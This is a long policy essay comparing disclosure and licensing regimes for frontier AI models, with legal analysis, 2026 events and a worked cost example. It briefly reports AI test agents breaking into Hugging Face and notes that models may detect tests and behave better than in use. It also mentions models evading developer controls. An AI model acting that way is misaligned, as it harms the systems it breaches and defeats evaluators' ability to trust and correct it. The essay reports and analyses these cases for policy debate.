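A challenger can block a law for a long time without winning the final judgment. The Ninth Circuit suspended California's climate-risk law in November 2025, and a year later the law was still on hold without a final decision. Developers could release several generations of AI models during a pause that long.

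### Would a licence censor a model?

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. The US government can forbid a publication on national security grounds only if it shows that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

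A licence restrains speech only if the thing it controls is speech, and it is unclear whether a model's weights are. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before sharing encryption software. A federal court held that his source code was speech, because programmers can read it and learn from it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that weights are more like object code, the instructions only a machine reads, and that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights.

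Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar argument about SB 1047, that model weights express nobody's message because no human writes them or can read them. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be pure speech. Even if weights are not speech, users could argue that withholding a model interferes with their right to write with it or read its output.

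If a court did treat a release as speech, Mark and Scher think a licence could still survive as an administrative restraint with four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a model
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify any refusal

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building such protections into any licence for weights, whether or not weights count as speech.

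The last safeguard would change licensing considerably, because officials would have to show that a model is dangerous, instead of the company showing that it is safe. Officials may also struggle to decide promptly if the tests take months. The informal federal reviews of summer 2026 had no published standards and no deadline for a decision.

A licence might also face strict scrutiny if it depended on what a model writes, such as instructions for a biological weapon. The government would have a good argument that preventing mass death is a compelling interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that precedent fits biological weapons better than the more speculative danger of losing control of AI.

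A federal licence also needs clear authority from Congress, because courts are unlikely to let an agency create such a far-reaching system under an old statute written for another purpose.

### Could Washington displace the state laws?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

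The order cannot repeal SB 53, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, but an agency can override state laws only within the powers Congress has given it.

Congress could displace state laws directly, and has so far declined to.

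| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and AB 2013 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; both start on 1 January 2027 |
| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws | Passed by the House in May 2025; removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, in July 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a federal disclosure rule for training data | Introduced in the House; not enacted |
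| Great American AI Act, with audits of frontier companies | Proposed; not enacted |
| Federal licence for frontier models | No statute |

A federal disclosure law would not automatically end state disclosure laws. Congress could set a minimum and let states require more, or forbid them to add anything. If it forbade additions, a weak federal law could leave the public with less information than it gets now. If Congress banned state rules without replacing them, companies would face no frontier AI disclosure requirements in the United States, although general laws against deception might still apply.

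SB 53's clause on federal standards covers only incident reports, so companies would still have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports unless Congress overrode those requirements.

Disclosure has some support among people who usually dislike regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

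### Which design rests on firmer ground?

Disclosure is easier to defend overall, because courts have upheld many laws that make businesses report facts, whereas no court has ruled on a licence for AI models. A state licence would be especially vulnerable because holding up a model in California could delay it nationwide, which would invite a claim that the state was interfering with interstate commerce.

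But not every disclosure requirement has this advantage. If weights are not speech, a licence is ordinary regulation of a dangerous product, and it could be easier to defend than a duty to publish opinions about catastrophic risk. The climate ruling suggests this, because one reason the court rejected the risk reports was that California could have regulated emissions directly, which would have restricted speech less. An AI company could likewise argue that a state trying to prevent biological weapons should require better filters instead of a report on the danger.

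## Does disclosure concentrate less power than licensing?

A legislature that could lawfully choose either disclosure or licensing would still have to ask who gains power from each. The answer depends mostly on who may enter the field, who decides whether to release a model, who holds the information about it, and whom officials can single out for punishment. Disclosure gives officials less control over these matters than licensing does, but it also takes very little control away from the companies.

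| Lever | Public disclosure | Confidential reporting | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter the field | Anyone who can afford the training and the paperwork | The same | Developers that satisfy the authority and can afford to wait |
| Who decides on release | Each company, for its own models | Each company, though officials may lean on it | The company and the authority must both agree |
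| Who holds the information | Everyone has part of it; the company keeps the rest | The company and a few officials | The company and the authority; the public only if the law says so |
| Whom officials can punish selectively | A company they choose to sue and can beat in court | The same, plus a company whose reports they choose to pass on | Any applicant, through refusal or delay |

SB 53 combines the first two columns, because companies publish some documents and send others to the state in confidence.

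### Who may enter the field?

A transparency law imposes a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Suppose the framework, risk summaries and incident reports cost a developer $5 million a year in staff and lawyers. That would be about 1% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. A company with $80 million in revenue would pay more than 6%, but SB 53 exempts it from most of these duties, unlike the EU's AI Act.

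Compliance also costs little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview reported in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing. He said this was very different from a future with only one or a few companies. If he is right about computing, repealing every transparency law would do little to help newcomers reach the frontier.

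Licensing would also make newcomers wait for approval. Suppose a start-up's only product is a new model and it has enough cash for six months. A 90-day review, the length the Trump administration first considered, would use up half of that cash before the start-up could sell anything. An established rival could keep selling its previous model during its own review. Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would also let a small company release a dangerous model without approval.

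### Who decides on release?

Disclosure leaves the decision with a handful of companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. Dean Ball generally prefers light regulation, but he also worries about private power. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He thinks open models, which many people can run and adapt, could reduce such imbalances. Amodei told Fortune that open models help only partly, since people still need computing power to train and run them.

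Under licensing, a single national authority would have a veto over every company's models, while each company controls only its own. A developer refused a license would have nowhere else in the country to apply, whereas a customer refused by Google can try OpenAI. Licensing can still seem to disperse power because it divides the decision to release a model. A company would need the authority's approval, and the authority could not force a company to release a model it wanted to hold back.

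### Who holds the information?

Anyone can read a published safety framework, so it gives officials no advantage over critics or competitors. Confidential reports do give officials an advantage, and the danger depends on the agency's other powers. Cal OES handles emergencies and cannot delay a release, so it has little leverage over a developer even if a report is alarming. A federal department that can restrict exports could use the same report to justify acting, whether or not the report was its real reason.

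A licensing authority would probably learn more than either, because applicants have a strong reason to answer every question. Licensing need not be secret, since a statute could require the authority to publish its findings. The informal federal system, however, would disclose even its rules only to the technology companies taking part, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

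### Whom can officials punish?

To punish a company under SB 53, the Attorney General has to sue it and prove a violation. The Attorney General can still choose which companies to sue, and vague frameworks make it easier to single one out. A hostile prosecutor could treat one company's loose wording as a broken promise and ignore similar wording in another company's framework. But both frameworks are public, so the company could point out the unequal treatment, and a judge would decide whether it had broken the law.

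Confidential reports are easier to misuse than public ones. California officials can choose whether to pass on an incident report, so they could send one company's report to an unfriendly legislator and withhold its rival's. The company would struggle to prove unequal treatment without seeing the rival's report.

A licensing authority can punish a company by delaying its license. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that developers recoup a significant share of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model would have four months at the frontier, a 30-day wait takes away about a quarter of that time. Delay does the most damage when officials impose it on only one company, because if every developer waits equally long, competing models arrive later too.

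The lost revenue can far exceed a fine under SB 53. If 19 days without its newest models cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue for that period, it would lose about $35 million at its third-quarter rate, or 35 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The federal government also did not have to prove anything in court first.

### What critics predicted, and what happened

Loesel (2026), of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* in early May, before the federal order. Loesel warns that a gatekeeper's demands can drift from safety to politics. Officials might start by asking for protections against cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China, where a light registration duty became a licence as regulators began to withhold approval until a model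 satisfied them on safety and ideology.

*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath's June analysis in Just Security, is about who would benefit. A chokepoint is a place through which money, goods or information must pass, and whoever controls it can reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. President Trump's order does not define the "trusted partners" who may get early access to a model. It calls for agencies to design the review "with AI developers" and mentions no other group.

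Heath therefore expected the largest companies to benefit from a system that appears to restrain them. A company with good access to the White House may gain more from influencing officials' decisions than from a general law. One law firm was already urging companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of being selected as trusted partners.

Ball makes a related argument in Hyperdimensional about who gets to use the models. If officials restrict a powerful model to a few users, those users will probably be organisations that already have money or political power, including the federal government. He thinks letting such a group use the technology out of public view is incompatible with a democratic republic.

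The events of June to August 2026 bear out some of these predictions better than others.

| Prediction | What happened | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Officials will punish companies they dislike | Only Anthropic lost models it had already released, during a legal fight with the Pentagon | Unequal treatment occurred; the motive is disputed |
| Officials will favour chosen partners | Officials approved early customers for GPT-5.6 without publishing criteria | They chose the partners; nobody has shown favouritism |
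| Restricted access will help the powerful | About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 first, up to 13 days before everyone else | Borne out briefly; lasting harm remains a prediction |
| Officials will extract unrelated concessions | Anthropic's three reported commitments all concerned security | No public evidence so far |
| The gatekeeper's role will grow | Officials went from a voluntary review to an export ban to approving customers in under four weeks | Borne out |
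| Officials will refuse every general release until they have a safety standard | Fable 5 returned and GPT-5.6 came out in early July, before officials finished their framework | Wrong in both cases |

Ball made the prediction in the last row on 26 June, but officials allowed both releases within two weeks.

The evidence is mixed on whether the government was punishing Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. But David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The later request to OpenAI also suggests that Anthropic's politics were not the officials' only concern.

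Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so this doesn't look like an attempt to exclude a rival. But a smaller company with the same evidence might not have had the personal access to get a meeting.

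The worst abuses that critics describe remain hypothetical. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family has invested. But officials could do both in secret, so the absence of public evidence of either is less reassuring than it would be under an open process.

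The government's role as gatekeeper may have grown further in July. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was taking control of which companies could use new models. One said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners for future limited releases. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

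Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the first users of their most powerful models themselves, and often included large business customers. Ball's objection to restricted access therefore applies to companies as well as governments. A transparency law would not stop a developer from selling its best model only to a few giant corporations.

### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

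Some critics suspect that the companies asking for stricter rules expect to benefit from them. Darren Kimura warned that OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 could build a "moat" around established developers, but he also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that more capable models might need such protections and that both statements could be true.

Anthropic faces the same charge over its proposal to let the government block dangerous models. On the day Amodei published the proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of locking in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this kind of capture to brand-name drugmakers designing an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market.

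Amodei replies in Fortune that such rules can be limited to the most advanced models, exempting less capable ones. He also wants to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks. The exemption answers the objection for a start-up that is far behind, but less well for a company about to catch up with Anthropic, because that company would face the approval process just as it became a serious competitor.

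Nobody can infer OpenAI's motives from its proposals, but Kimura's charge would be much weaker if California applied the new monitoring duty only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because the cost would then fall mainly on OpenAI and its largest competitors.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law intended to reduce risk without "locking today's industry structure into law". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that under the plan the state would do most of the work while today's leading companies remained indispensable partners. Heath thinks such cooperation lets large companies gain legitimacy from the state while keeping competitors out.

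The plan would also replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal framework. Companies would have fewer rules to follow, but federal officials could more easily protect a company that won their favour, because California, New York and Illinois could no longer enforce their own frontier safety laws against it.

### Rules or discretion?

The informal federal reviews left almost everything to officials' discretion, and a statute could leave them much less. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. Her objection is to officials who can decide without published rules, and she proposes several limits:

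- **A public trigger.** Developers should be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review a model. Export rules have long published the strength of encryption that triggers controls while keeping the government's tests classified.
- **A deadline.** If officials have not finished when the time runs out, the developer may release the model, unless they can invoke a specific legal power to restrict it.
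- **Written reasons.** Officials must choose from a fixed set of outcomes, such as approval with conditions, and explain the choice against published standards.
- **An appeal.** The developer can take the case to a different government authority.
- **Public reporting.** The government publishes how many models it reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.

She would also publish the criteria for choosing early users. By her count, about 100 organisations had approved access in early August, and nobody outside the process knew how they had qualified.

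The deadline probably limits the agency's power the most. Because release is automatic once the deadline passes, officials can't punish a company by leaving its application unread, whereas a developer that wins an appeal after four months is left with an outdated model. But an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined. If five companies applied in the same week, the agency might have to choose which models to examine properly, which would give it back some discretion.

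OpenAI's plan goes further and removes the veto. The most capable models would have to be tested by CAISI, the federal testing unit, before public release. CAISI could recommend protections but could not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response, and could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed a statutory deadline. This is closer to a transparency law with a waiting period than to a licence. Officials would learn a lot and could embarrass a company, but the company could still release the model if it was willing to accept that.

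In his June essay, Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency legislation "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but it also warns against overly broad regulatory power. Rozenshtein notes that, days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Amodei also asked for protections against political favouritism.

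An independent agency could provide some of that protection, but recent experience is discouraging. Ball reports that CAISI hired a director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired the director within days. According to Axios, the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director were feuding in June over the administration's AI response. Congress can write a deadline into a statute more easily than it can make an agency independent in practice.

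A licensing agency would also be hard to abolish. Ball told 80,000 Hours that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early choices can lock a country into a poor system. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, partly because he thought only small steps made sense while the technology's future was so unclear. Legislators could repeal a duty to publish reports without much disruption, but an agency would have staff and established procedures, and companies would have learned to satisfy it.

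A licence with De Mooy's limits would concentrate less power than the informal pressure of summer 2026 if it replaced that pressure. But the Commerce Department would keep its export controls unless Congress restricted them, so officials could use the licensing statute against one company and export controls against another. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, whatever its legal authority, and perhaps a power for Congress to override the restriction. Congress could adopt those protections without creating a licence, and officials would then have to be open about their dealings with developers.

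### Does a weak law invite a heavy hand?

A government that has prepared little may improvise when frightened, and Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that this happened in 2026. A draft executive order that leaked about seven months before he wrote had called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion", and some officials had treated state transparency laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws were meant to prevent. When Mythos made the danger hard to deny, the administration had no safety standard to apply and few technical experts to write one.

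On this view, a stronger disclosure law could protect companies from arbitrary power later by helping officials build knowledge before they need it. But better disclosure might not have prevented the crackdown, because Anthropic had already told the government about Mythos. Sacks complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The government received the warning, but there was no agreed procedure for responding to it.

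California responded differently after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, with a lawsuit and public proposals for a stronger law instead of secret pressure. SB 53 had proved weak, but it gave the state a statute to amend, and the Attorney General could go to court, so nobody had to ask OpenAI for an informal favour.

Two cases can't show which kinds of law invite pressure, especially since the governments differ in many other ways. But they suggest that officials need a lawful way to act on what they learn. Axios observed in June that Congress was stalled on AI as the midterm elections approached, while the administration shaped the industry case by case. A federal disclosure law with no emergency procedure would have left the administration to handle emergencies the same way.

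### Regulating companies instead of models

Much of a licensing authority's leverage comes when a developer has finished a model but cannot yet sell it. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose regulating the company that develops frontier AI, whatever models it produces, so the rules would not depend on that moment.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. A high threshold would exempt small companies and reduce pressure towards market concentration. It would also let regulators, who have few experts, focus on a few firms.

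This trigger would treat some companies differently than SB 53 does. A start-up that had raised billions, spent $1.5 billion on research and earned $80 million would fall under the main rules for the first time. A company that earned $600 million but spent $200 million on AI would fall outside them, even if it had trained a frontier model. Spending is a better indicator than revenue that a company is trying to build the most powerful systems, though neither measures how dangerous a system is.

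Ball and Ramakrishnan also have practical objections to computing thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it use more computation to answer each question. The computation is hard to count, too, because legislators must decide whether to include failed training runs or the work of generating artificial training data, and two states may decide differently.

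They compare AI regulation with the regulation of medicine and finance. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for regulators to approve individual products. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its internal processes, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI developer that constantly changes its models and uses some only internally is more like the bank.

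Under this approach, a company could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in any of its systems, and report major decisions when it makes them. Officials would not need to decide what counts as a new model. If the law required only disclosure, they would also have no applications to delay.

But regulation of companies can also be strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from transparency duties to the permanent inspections and operating licences used for nuclear power plants, and do not choose between them. A company-wide licence could concentrate even more power than approval of individual models, because an authority could stop everything the company does by withdrawing the licence.

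Companies might try to escape the rules by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in such a small industry. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below any spending threshold. Rules for the largest developers would then miss many of the people able to cause a catastrophe. Extending strict controls to all of them could threaten personal liberty, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would work for long without intensive international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which gives no one a veto over who may build AI.

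## What can a licence do that disclosure cannot?

A licensing authority can refuse permission before any harm occurs. A disclosure law relies on someone responding later, such as a scientist who criticises, a prosecutor who sues or a legislature that amends the law. Those responses cannot prevent harm that is sudden, irreversible or complete before anyone reads the report.

Many harms leave time to respond. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, critics can get it corrected after the first few cases. A pandemic does not leave that time, and neither does the release of a dangerous model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

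Disclosure can still prevent some of these harms, because a company that expects criticism or a lawsuit may take more care. But this incentive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, whether its model causes $20 billion or $500 billion in damage.

### Dangers that no report mentions

A company can disclose only the risks it knows about. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection. OpenAI apparently did not foresee that its test agents would break into Hugging Face, so even an honest report written beforehand would not have mentioned the risk. A licence helps with unknown risks only if the licensing authority demands tests that the company would not have run, or spots a pattern in results from several companies.

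SB 53 requires nothing from a company below its computing threshold, and California would struggle to enforce it against a foreign laboratory. Licensing has a similar problem, but a licensing law could make companies that rent out computing power turn away unlicensed customers. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, a study of whether drug approval is a good model for AI, note that these companies may also be able to detect large training runs that developers have not reported. The law could not make data centres abroad turn customers away, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries where compliance costs less might attract laboratories.

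### Publicity does not end a race

A company may publicly admit that it is moving too fast but keep its pace because its rivals won't slow down. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

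If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would lose about half its lead by waiting six weeks alone, but none of it if every competitor had to wait as long. A law can impose the same delay on everyone, while a published report only lets each company see what the others are doing. Amodei concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

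That argument supports binding rules, and a licence is only one kind. A statute could require every large developer to run the same tests, and penalise those that didn't, without making any of them wait for approval.

### The early case for approval

Anderljung and colleagues made one of the first detailed cases for regulating frontier models. The 24 contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. Besides the problem of undetected abilities, they argued that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release, and that dangerous abilities can spread quickly once others copy, steal or reproduce the model.

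Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments set safety standards, get a clear view of what developers are doing, and make sure developers comply. The second includes disclosure and whistleblower protection, so SB 53 covers much of it. They thought self-regulation would probably not secure compliance. They considered giving a supervisory authority the power to punish violations, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

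They saw options between simply releasing a model and banning it. For example, a risk assessment might justify release with extra safeguards. They also warned that regulators could stifle innovation by doing too much, or fall behind the technology by moving too slowly.

According to a 2023 paper, existing models did not yet appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety. That was a good reason to wait before creating a licence, but it is a weaker one now that OpenAI has designated Astra as "Critical" for hacking.

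### How a veto produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Many laws require tests without giving the regulator a veto, and many permits require no tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that each power strengthens the other.

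The veto lets the regulator dictate the tests, because a company that runs the wrong ones will not get approval. It also leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator probably wants stronger evidence than the company needs to convince itself. In medicine, the newest products bring the most profit, so even a rich company has to think about its next application. A good reputation with the regulator can make approval both likelier and faster. (That dependence also gives officials leverage they can abuse.)

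When a company needs a licence, the authority can refuse to decide until it receives a missing test result, which gives the company a reason to run even difficult tests. SB 53 lacks this effect, because a company can skip any difficult test that it has not promised to run in its own framework.

Drug companies' behaviour after approval suggests how much the veto matters. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Some of the remaining studies may have needed more time, and the FDA can still withdraw an approved drug, but a company has less reason to hurry once it is selling its product.

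### Where the comparison with medicines fits badly

Developers keep changing their models, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same, and it is unclear which changes should require a new application. Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug that fails its trials can sit safely on a shelf, whereas somebody could steal and use an unreleased model. An authority might therefore have to approve training as well as release, which would give it much more power.

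Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. They have decades of data on harms such as liver damage, and trials with enough patients to estimate how often they happen. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Testers can try to imagine how a model might cause one, but Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

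Regulators need staff to enforce a licence. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks already send regulators hundreds of figures every quarter. AI developers report far less information to far fewer officials.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not yet exist. They think the most important obstacle may be the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Another is the difficulty of enforcing strict tests and restrictions. They do not think either obstacle is permanent.

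### One release under three rules

Even a competent authority will approve some dangerous models and block some safe ones. The example below uses illustrative figures to show when a veto is still worth having.

Suppose a safe model would bring society $1 billion of benefits a month for ten months. There is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefits and causes a loss of $500 billion unless somebody stops it in time. A legislature can choose among three rules:

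- **Publication.** The company releases the model and its safety report on the same day. If the model is dangerous, outside readers get it withdrawn in time in 20% of cases.
- **Delay.** The company publishes the report and waits two months before release. Readers have longer to persuade it to hold back, and succeed with 50% of dangerous models.
- **Veto.** An authority spends the same two months on a review. It catches 80% of dangerous models but also permanently blocks 10% of safe ones.

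Publication has an expected benefit of 99% of $10 billion, or $9.9 billion, and an expected loss of 1% × 80% × $500 billion, or $4 billion, for a net benefit of $5.9 billion. The delay loses two months of benefits and reduces the expected loss to $2.5 billion, for a net benefit of $5.4 billion. The veto has an expected benefit of 99% × 90% × $8 billion, or about $7.1 billion, and an expected loss of $1 billion. Its net benefit is $6.1 billion, slightly more than publication's.

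The ranking changes easily. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Publication | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $5.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous | $9.6 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 1 model in 20 is dangerous | −$10.5 billion | −$4.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| After release, readers never act in time | $4.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
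| The authority misses half of dangerous models | $5.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Waiting or review takes four months | $5.9 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.3 billion |

The result depends most on the chance that a model is dangerous. With the other figures unchanged, the veto beats publication only if more than about 0.92% of such models are dangerous. Nobody can estimate that chance for a new model precisely enough to tell 0.9% from 1%, so two reasonable people could agree on everything else and still choose different rules. If one model in 20 is dangerous, the veto is clearly better, because releasing models under publication alone is worse than never releasing them.

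The authority also has to be good at catching dangerous models. If it misses half of them, society would be better off with no rule at all, which leaves $4.9 billion. Publication leaves the same amount if readers never act in time, as is the case with a downloadable model that nobody can recall.

The example probably overstates the cost of a veto, because a company whose safe model is blocked could usually improve its evidence and apply again. It also ignores the extra care companies might take before applying. If the prospect of a veto halved the chance of danger, the veto's result would rise to $6.7 billion. But the example leaves out the harm officials could do by abusing a veto, and none of the three rules would prevent a loss during internal testing.

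### Amodei's November plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation that would go beyond approval at release. He still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". The commentator Michael Parekh summarises the plan's five elements (Parekh (2026), in *AI*), which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

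- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed private testers would test the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
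- Models that passed set levels of capability could not be trained or released without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first element extends what SB 53 already requires. The second and fifth would amount to licensing and would cover the internal work that a review at release misses.

The waiting period, which Amodei suggests should last 60 to 90 days, is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves with little human guidance. It would delay a company's use of a new model to develop the next one, but not sales of the new model. Suppose a company finishes a frontier model every six months and normally uses it immediately to develop the next one. The wait would make its researchers rely on the older model for a third to a half of each cycle, giving people more time to study the new model before it could influence its successor.

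Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, about 8% of such a cycle, during which it may still use the model for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Amodei's recommendation and his company's practice to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has said the wait may grow. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

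OpenAI made a related proposal on the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that laboratories should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Like a licence, this would put the burden of proof on the developer.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a much weaker, confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's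 draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that the government would have to persuade a judge in Washington.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay the evaluators, provided payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department.

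The word "imminent" would make the bill hard to use against the model in the example above. A 1% chance of losing $500 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, which is a strong reason for caution. But government lawyers would have to tell the judge that the model was 99% likely to be harmless, and that any attack might be months away. They could probably win only with evidence that the model was already out of control or that somebody was about to misuse it.

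Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. In June the government took Fable 5 offline with a letter, without going to court first. Hashim would be right if the draft's procedure replaced that power, though the change would also protect companies from similar shutdowns.

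The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After the backlash, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Critics of the November plan

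Some safety advocates think Anthropic is still moving far too fast. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day wait is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not remove the danger. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of perhaps nine months. With a new model every six months, a company's researchers would then always be working with a model one or two generations old.

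Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about protecting state laws but considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, an authority that held every company to Anthropic's current standards would still approve models that are too dangerous.

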